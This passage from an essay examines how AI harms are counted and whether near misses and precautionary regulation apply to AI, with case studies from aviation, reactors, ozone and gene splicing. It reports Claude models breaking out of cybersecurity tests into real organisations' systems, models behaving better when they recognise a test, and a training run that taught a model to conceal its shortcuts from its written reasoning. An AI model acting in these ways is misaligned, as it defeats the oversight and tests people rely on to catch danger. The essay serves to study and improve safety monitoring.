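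Anthropic had been slow to find more serious events that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July, after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had got out onto the open internet. Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations between April and July. The review was thorough, but it took a rival's announcement to prompt it. The OECD monitor's entry on the events, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, so counting incidents by entry date would place them up to five months late.

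Automatic monitoring helps, but it works best on faults that are easy to recognize. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied failures at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services, and monitors caught the rest.

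A conventional monitor raises an alarm if, for example, more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A fluent but wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't count as a failed request, and users were often the first to notice bad output. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Part of the gap is probably because the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. These incidents were service faults, such as slow responses and failed launches, and few would count as harm to a person. But if people had to find so many of these faults, monitors are unlikely to be better at detecting harm that builds up over months of polite conversation.

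### When good behaviour in tests misleads

Companies also test their models before release, partly to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. A good result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because they contained software that detected the test and cleaned up the exhaust until it was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

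Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a capable AI model can learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use.

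In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that recognising a test affected how models behaved. Models took fewer secret, forbidden actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. A model that passes a safety test may therefore be less safe than its score suggests, and we cannot tell from the score alone how much less safe.

Some bad behaviour persists whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic edited the transcript of one to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The result suggests that people should not dismiss a failed test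 on the grounds that the model probably knew it was a test.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, in which a model sometimes admits to cheating. Google found in October 2026 that training can make this evidence less reliable. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's approach to safety for its new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

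*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about a run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. During the run, features of the model's solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more common, while its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words would have thought that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

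The run was not part of any model that Google released, and even at the end the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. Google takes the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result is still a problem for outsiders trying to judge safety, because a fall in admitted cheating can mean that a model cheats less or that it admits less, and they cannot tell which if they see only the reasoning.

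### When the record exaggerates harm

The filters hide many harms, but those that get through can be counted more than once. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other. News about a death can continue for years, through the lawsuit, the trial and the anniversary, and each new burst of coverage may create another entry. This is partly why 85 matches on chatbots and self-harm yielded only four cases.

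The same thing happens on a larger scale. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, where human editors check each entry. Allmendinger and colleagues later combined both databases with a third, dropped reports in which AI had not contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed.

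The number of entries in a database is a poor measure of the scale of harm. In the AI Incident Database, two of the entries about Claude's actions in cybersecurity tests have 16 news reports each, while another entry, with only one report, covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of children. One entry this broad can account for most of a year's total. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the database, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two such entries.

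Journalists also give far more coverage to sudden, dramatic events with an articulate English-speaking victim than to slow harms elsewhere, and more to a well-known chatbot than to an obscure scoring system. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD's own study of media reports found that attention varies widely between topics and over time. Xavier considers the coverage useful as an early warning but incomplete as a measure of harm. A chatbot that talks somebody out of suicide rarely makes the news, so even an accurate list of deaths would leave out any lives saved.

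The count of AI incidents can rise because more people are using AI or reporting incidents, so a rising count does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous. Over-reporting some events also doesn't make up for missing others. Ten articles about one death, for example, don't help anyone find a biased credit model that nobody has noticed. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with some double counting probably undercounts most types of harm, because so much goes unreported.

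One suggestion is to compare reported harms from one year to the next, since a bias that stays constant will largely cancel out. This works for a harm that the press has covered steadily for decades, but it is less dependable for AI, where a single lawsuit or famous break-in can prompt reporters and companies to look for similar past events they had missed.

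## What can be learned from near misses?

Some disasters repeat an earlier near miss almost exactly. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely.

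The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the mistake in *Boeing 727-231*. A controller cleared Flight 514 for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The side view on the pilots' chart covered only the last six miles, where 1,800 feet was safe, but the overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet further out. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. They assumed the controller was watching them on radar and would warn them of high ground, while the controller assumed avoiding it was the crew's job.

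The United pilots had reported their own early descent to a new safety programme inside the airline, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) says the FAA was also told. According to the FAA, United spoke to the control tower at Dulles but saw no need to take the matter further. In either case, nobody had a reliable way to pass the warning to other airlines.

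The crash, unlike the near miss, led the FAA to order airlines to fit an alarm that sounds when a plane is about to fly into the ground. Engineers had already developed the device. The FAA credits the alarm and its successors with helping to cut such accidents from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

The crash also led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names and returns a dated slip as proof of filing. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts those who can fix it. A 1996 alert, for example, concerned confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana.

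The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has had no other violation in the past five years. Reports of crimes or accidents are not protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached. These rules give pilots a selfish reason to report their honest mistakes.

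NASA says that by 1996 the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality, and had issued more than 2,500 alerts. NASA is sure the system has saved lives, which is likely, though nobody can count the crashes it prevented.

### Why people feel safer after a near miss

A warning also has to alarm the people who receive it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a fault, and the craft kept working only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw ended the mission. Participants rated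 the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In a second set of experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same figures on how often storms wrecked rovers, but told only some participants that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed. That group was more likely to drive on. Outside a laboratory, a few safe trips would be some evidence, though weak, that storms are less dangerous than people feared. But these participants already knew the odds, and the near misses mainly changed how dangerous the storm felt.

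The effect depends on how people see the event. In a later study, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that *almost happened*. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience of the hazard.

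A tenant whose heater leaked while her window was open could tell her landlord that nobody was hurt, or that she would have died if the night had been colder and she had closed the window. Both are true, but the second is more likely to get the heater replaced, and most people don't think of it unprompted. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, concludes that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat them as warnings.

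### How a fault becomes normal

When near misses keep happening, people can stop noticing that anything is wrong. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber seals called O-rings to hold in burning gas. The gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable. After one flight, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the later disaster, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so there was no safety factor once they did.

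On 28 January 1986 a seal failed on the shuttle Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. It was about 2°C at launch, far colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term *the normalisation of deviance* for the way people come to accept a departure from the design because nothing terrible has happened yet.

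Earlier launches had given a clear warning about cold. O-rings were damaged in four of the 21 launches at 16°C or warmer and in every colder launch. But the discussion on the night before the Challenger launch dealt mainly with the flights that had damage. Some of those had launched in warm weather, so the pattern was hard to see without the undamaged flights, which showed how much safer warm launches were.

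An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which then gushed from the top of a connected drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that liquid levels had been abnormally high in almost every start-up since 2000. BP investigated none of those start-ups, and only three of eight known earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same drum. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without an accident can feed "a dangerous and growing sense of complacency".

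### Turning a near miss into a number

Near misses can also show how much of a clean record is luck. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 flats and nobody dies one winter, but gas builds up in five of them while the tenants happen to have a window open. If tenants leave a window open on 80% of winter nights, each leak had a 20% chance of killing someone. Five such leaks would cause one death on average, and the chance that nobody would die was only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The landlord would have learned much less from the absence of deaths alone.

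The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied this reasoning to reactors since 1979. Its analysts take the faults a plant actually had and calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too, damaging the reactor's core. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure over an area of about 16 square inches. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years.

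The plant had two other faults. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump, the pit from which pumps recycle cooling water after a leak, and certain pumps would have failed if debris reached them. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery. Its most likely route to core damage had three steps:

1. The lid bursts and causes a large leak. The analysts put the chance at 0.03 for the year, compared with about five in a million normally.
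2. Debris blocks the sump, with a chance of 0.2.
3. Nobody manages to keep the cooling going despite the blockage, with a chance of 0.8.

Multiplying these gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048. The NRC's figure for this route is 0.0044, mainly because its model used a slightly lower leak rate. Adding every other route gives a total of 0.0062, or about one in 160. The normal figure for a year was 0.000063, so the faults had made core damage roughly 100 times as likely.

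An inspector who assessed each of the three faults separately would have missed most of the danger. The damaged lid alone would have added about 0.0006 to the risk, and each of the other two faults only a few millionths. Together they added 0.006, about ten times the sum of their separate effects, because the damaged lid made a leak likely and the other faults disabled the systems meant to deal with one.

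These figures are estimates based partly on expert judgement about how likely the lid was to burst, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from about 0.002 to 0.03. Core damage might not have released radiation, because the concrete building around the reactor was intact. But even the lowest result is above 0.001, the NRC's threshold for a "significant" event. According to the NRC (2004), 18 events had passed that threshold since 1979, and only four, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, were worse than Davis-Besse.

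AI has no comparable model. Reactor engineers know the main routes to core damage and have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has such records for the safeguards around AI. If the report about the Chinese ship is accurate, for example, officials caught the chatbot's error moments before the operation, but nobody can say whether they would catch nine such errors in ten or only five. Asking which safeguard stopped the harm and how often it would work is still worthwhile, even if the answer is only a rough range.

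### Do small failures predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths at the top by the same proportion.

Manuele (2011) calls this a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich*. Nobody has found Heinrich's data, and his description of it changed between editions of his book. He first wrote that the 330 accidents all had "the same cause", but in later editions he wrote that they were of the same kind and happened to the same person. His "major" injuries included almost anything that needed more than first aid. Manuele also points out that between 1999 and 2003, American insurance claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much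 as those below $2,000, so preventing minor injuries had not prevented serious ones to the same degree.

National figures show a similar gap. The rate of recorded workplace injuries in the United States fell by 65% between 1993 and 2016, yet the 5,190 deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a rate against a total, and the workforce had grown. BP's Texas City refinery is a better example. Managers there concentrated on slips, trips and vehicle accidents while the safety of the refinery's equipment and procedures got worse. Preventing slips and trips does not protect workers when a tower overflows, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that executives relied too heavily on injury statistics.

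Some near misses do predict deaths, however. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They compared mines that had a death in a given year with mines that did not, and looked at what each had reported the year before:

| Average reports per 200,000 hours worked | Mines with a death the next year | Mines without |
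|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Injuries that cost working days | 3.62 | 1.70 |

Near misses were nearly seven times as common at mines where somebody later died as at other mines, while injuries were only about twice as common. Once hours worked and other incidents were accounted for, each extra near miss was still associated with 2% higher odds of a death the following year, but injuries no longer predicted deaths. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) found a 3% increase for near misses in data from 2006 to 2017, though the two studies share many of the same mines and years.

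The likely reason is that the near misses mines must report include roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for more than half an hour, any of which could easily have killed someone. Manuele himself accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy machinery or electricity. The studies do not prove that fixing the cause of each near miss prevents deaths, since a badly run mine may have more near misses and more deaths. Yorio and colleagues also found that mines reported more near misses after a death, perhaps because people had become more willing to report them.

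A small AI failure is a useful warning of a larger one only if both could have the same cause. A lawyer who files a court document citing cases invented by a chatbot has trusted a fluent answer without checking it. An officer who believes a chatbot about a ship's cargo makes the same mistake with far more at stake. But invented cases are little evidence of whether a model would evade the people monitoring it, and a developer who stopped a model from inventing cases would have no reason to think it had become less likely to evade monitoring.

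Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was harmless, but an AI agent that carried out example tasks on a bank's live payment system could do serious damage. The AI failures most like a roof fall in a mine are those that would have been grave if the system had had more access. The Hugging Face break-in therefore deserves more attention than thousands of wrong answers.

Some dangers may produce no small failures. If a model misbehaves only when it has a real chance of succeeding, its developers could collect near misses diligently for years without finding the kind they most need.

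## When have governments acted before anyone died?

When a danger produces no small failures, governments have little besides theory to guide them. In the 1970s, American authorities twice restricted a useful technology on theory alone, before anyone could identify a victim. One theory turned out to be right and the other largely wrong.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually grew the result, *recombinant DNA*, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Some of the scientists feared that they might create a new germ by accident. On 26 July 1974 eleven of them published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of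 experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria.

Hardly anyone had studied the hazards in a laboratory, so the letter describes the concern as one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists objected, but by all accounts everyone observed the moratorium.

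Seven months later about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than lab coats, restricted access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. High-risk ones needed airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, remained off limits. The participants wanted the standards to start strict and to change as they learned more.

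The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but those researchers did most of the work. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research and passed none.

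The main drawback was delay, and much of it came from the way NIH wrote the rules. Fredrickson, who directed NIH, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. But NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. He also regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic.

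NIH's revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979 and, unlike the originals, included a procedure for further changes. NIH then relaxed them quickly. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with the standard strain, which Johnson says was the host in about 80% of all studies.

Twenty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By then most of the experiments were free of regulation, so the precautions cannot explain the good record. Because scientists had done so many experiments, the record is strong evidence of safety.

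The letter of 1974 was largely a false alarm, though nobody could have known that at the time. It also did fairly little harm, since most of the research restarted within a year. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argues that the pause won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws. Berg organised the conference, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but Congress did not restrict the research.

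### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They aren't flammable or toxic, and they had passed all the usual safety tests. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that their stability was the problem. Because nothing destroys CFCs in the lower atmosphere, they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so less ozone would mean more skin cancer, but the extra cases would look like any others.

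Three US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans on 17 March 1978, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone was less than four years old. The agencies used powers they already had over chemicals, drugs and household products. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for these sprays by 15 October, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Inhalers and some other essential sprays were exempt.

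The ban cost consumers little because substitutes already existed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), one of the three agencies, said that the ban would affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the country each year, and that most of the others already used different propellants.

According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the ban cut the use of CFCs in American spray cans by about 95% and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half. But companies kept finding new uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents, where they were harder to replace. By 1985 the United States was using more CFCs than it had before the 1974 warning.

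People often remember the international agreements as a response to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but some of the action came first:

| Date | Event | What scientists knew about ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | Theory only |
| 17 March 1978 | US agencies ban most CFC sprays | Theory only |
| 22 March 1985 | Countries adopt the Vienna Convention | Theory, with better computer models |
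| 16 May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | A large seasonal loss over Antarctica, cause unknown |
| 16 September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol | The hole was well known, but its cause was unproven |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports on ozone trends | Proof of loss, with CFCs to blame |

The Vienna Convention committed countries to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States and 22 other countries agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989, and to halve them by 1998.

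Sources disagree about how much the hole contributed to the Montreal agreement. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, plays down its role in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He says that most scientists then regarded the hole as an anomaly, which computer models had not predicted and which might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. EPA, by contrast, lists the hole among the discoveries that led countries to discuss a treaty. The hole probably helped to move countries from promising research to promising cuts, but the negotiators still acted before anyone had proved that CFCs were responsible.

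*How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) presents the treaty as a leading example of the precautionary principle. Under this family of rules, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay protection.

Waiting for a visible loss of ozone would have been a poor strategy. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, to about two, with no visible effect on ozone. Then it crossed a threshold that nobody had predicted, and by the early 1980s the ozone over one British research station was falling by about 40% each spring. Even then, the warning was nearly missed. The British team hesitated to publish such a strange result, and the software that processed American satellite data had set the low readings aside as probable errors.

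The treaty was costly. CFCs had thousands of uses, and European governments, which were close to their chemical companies, opposed controls for years. Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker.

Later evidence showed that the treaty was too weak. Holding chlorine at its existing level would have made the hole permanent. The countries met again in 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the treaty required regular reviews of the science.

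The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), attributes that year's greater ozone loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

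### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic.

Nobody fell ill after three mishaps at American government laboratories in 2014, but the mishaps made a pathogen's escape easier to imagine. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that about 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated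 with H5N1.

These near misses showed that good laboratories make serious mistakes, but none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each year of work on such viruses in one laboratory had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam experiments, replied that it would take billions of years for the work to start one. They had no accidents of this type to count, so their estimates depended on assumptions about how often workers become infected and how well a laboratory would contain an infection.

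The White House acted while scientists still disagreed. On 17 October 2014, about three months after the last of the laboratory mishaps came to light, it paused new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them continue, including some on MERS, which was still killing people in the Middle East.

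NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after a long study of the risks and benefits. In its place, the health department set up a panel to review proposals before NIH funded them. The panel reviewed only three projects in about four years, and critics took this as a sign that its definition of risky research was too narrow.

A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, so scientists lost work without knowing what the permanent rules would be.

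It is still unclear whether the original warning was right. No known outbreak has come from an American experiment of this kind, but nobody can say whether one would have happened without the pause. Withholding federal money also could not stop research funded by other governments or private donors. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. If the virus came from a laboratory accident, the general warning about accidents was right, although scientists may not have altered the virus.

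### Two decisions about Boeing aircraft

Aviation offers a closer comparison, because the FAA acted quickly on one Boeing aircraft and slowly on another only six years later.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked at Boston airport. The passengers had already left. Four days later the US transport secretary announced a safety review but said he would have no reservations about flying on a 787. On 16 January a battery on another 787 began to smoke in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day.

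Nobody had died, and investigators did not know what had caused either failure. But the two failures meant that Boeing's safety estimate was almost certainly wrong. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of such events was at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more was about one in 20,000.

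The grounding lasted about three months and affected only 50 aircraft, six of them American, though airlines had to cancel thousands of flights. Boeing spaced and insulated the battery cells better and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the plane. Investigators later found that a short circuit inside a cell had started the Boston fire, but they never established what caused the short. In January 2014 a cell overheated on a 787 in Tokyo, and the new design contained the damage.

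The FAA had much more evidence after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight plunged into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within days investigators suspected the automated flight-control system, which had forced the nose down because of a faulty sensor. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

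On 3 December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The FAA still thought the risk was tolerable for the few months Boeing needed to fix it.

The arithmetic helps to explain why. The forecast covered about 4,800 aircraft flying for about 45 years, or 216,000 aircraft-years, and implied one crash for every 14,400 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred MAXs had entered service, and together they would fly little more than 100 aircraft-years over the next four months. At that rate, the chance of a second crash in those months was less than 1%, even without the reminder to pilots.

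But the figures relied on an assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By December investigators knew of two crews who had faced the fault, both on the same plane. One landed safely in the evening, and the other crashed the next morning. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance that at least one of the two would fail was only about 2%. Two cases are weak evidence, but they were a good reason to doubt the 99% assumption behind the forecast.

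On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the FAA's reminder instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move it by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after that, while the FAA said it had found no basis to do so. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two crashed flights had behaved alike. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion.

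In both cases, the FAA had the same legal power and only one manufacturer, Boeing, to deal with. The most important difference was probably that the MAX seemed to have an easy stopgap, which was to instruct pilots. No instruction could make a burning battery safe, so the FAA required Boeing to show that the 787 was safe before it flew again. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could assume that trained crews would cope, and it looked for proof that the MAX was unsafe.

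### What made early action possible

Four conditions recur in these cases. People understood roughly how the harm would happen, only a few organisations had to change, the authorities already had the power to act, and those affected had something else to use:

| Decision | Mechanism understood? | Few actors? | Existing power? | Substitute available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing guidelines, 1976 | Plausible but untested | Yes | Yes, through funding | Yes, weakened bacteria |
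| US spray-can ban, 1978 | Yes, in theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, other propellants |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, in theory | Few producers, many users | No, it needed a treaty | For some uses |
| Virus research pause, 2014 | Yes | Yes, within the US | Yes, through funding | For some studies |
| Boeing 787 grounding, 2013 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, other aircraft |
| Boeing 737 MAX left flying, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, other aircraft |

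The four conditions seem to make early action easier, but the 737 MAX met all of them and the FAA still waited. The Montreal Protocol met fewer of them and came 13 years after the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, while the spray-can ban came less than four years after it.

The early measures were also narrow. The 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, the 1978 ban did not cover refrigerators, and the 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses. A narrow measure does less harm if the warning proves false, but it may leave most of the danger in place if the warning is right, as the United States found when its use of CFCs rose again.

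These cases cannot show how often early action succeeds, because people remember them for being unusual. A fair test would take every serious warning from a given period, including those that governments ignored and those where the feared harm never happened, and record what followed each one. Governments have also waited decades to act on good warnings and sometimes acted at great cost on bad ones.

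### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

AI partly meets the condition of few actors. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A government could regulate all the companies within its borders as easily as the FAA can regulate Boeing. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody can recall CFCs already in the air.

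The mechanism is clear for some harms, such as those that follow when people trust a chatbot's answer without checking it. It is less certain how a model might escape human control. Researchers have a theory and some worrying test results, but those results are a much weaker guide than the laboratory measurements behind the case against CFCs in 1978. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way every time, while the next AI model may not behave like the one that was tested.

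Existing legal power over AI is harder to find. The FAA can ground an airliner overnight because no airliner may carry passengers without its approval. NIH could set rules for gene splicing because it paid for most of the research. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so withholding government grants would change little. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk to society, but no US agency has an equivalent power.

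Whether AI has substitutes depends on what a government wants to stop. If one model proves dangerous, most users can switch to an older version or a rival's product, much as airlines could fly other planes. But a halt to all more capable models would leave no substitute for the greater capability that companies are selling and that rival countries fear going without.

AI also has larger commercial stakes than gene splicing did in 1974, when the industry barely existed. Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar would work for issues with strong economic interests, because the scientists at Asilomar settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. CFCs are the better comparison. The United States quickly banned the use that was easiest to replace, but the uses that industry most depended on kept growing until there was a treaty. If AI follows that precedent, a government might withdraw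 a single faulty model on early evidence, but limits on all frontier AI would probably need much stronger evidence or an agreement between rivals.

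## What has waiting for proof cost?

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA waited for stronger evidence, and a second plane crashed about four months later. Other delays have lasted decades. The damage from a delay depends on how long the harm takes to appear, who has to prove it, how fast it grows and whether anyone can still undo it.

### Asbestos: harm that appears decades later

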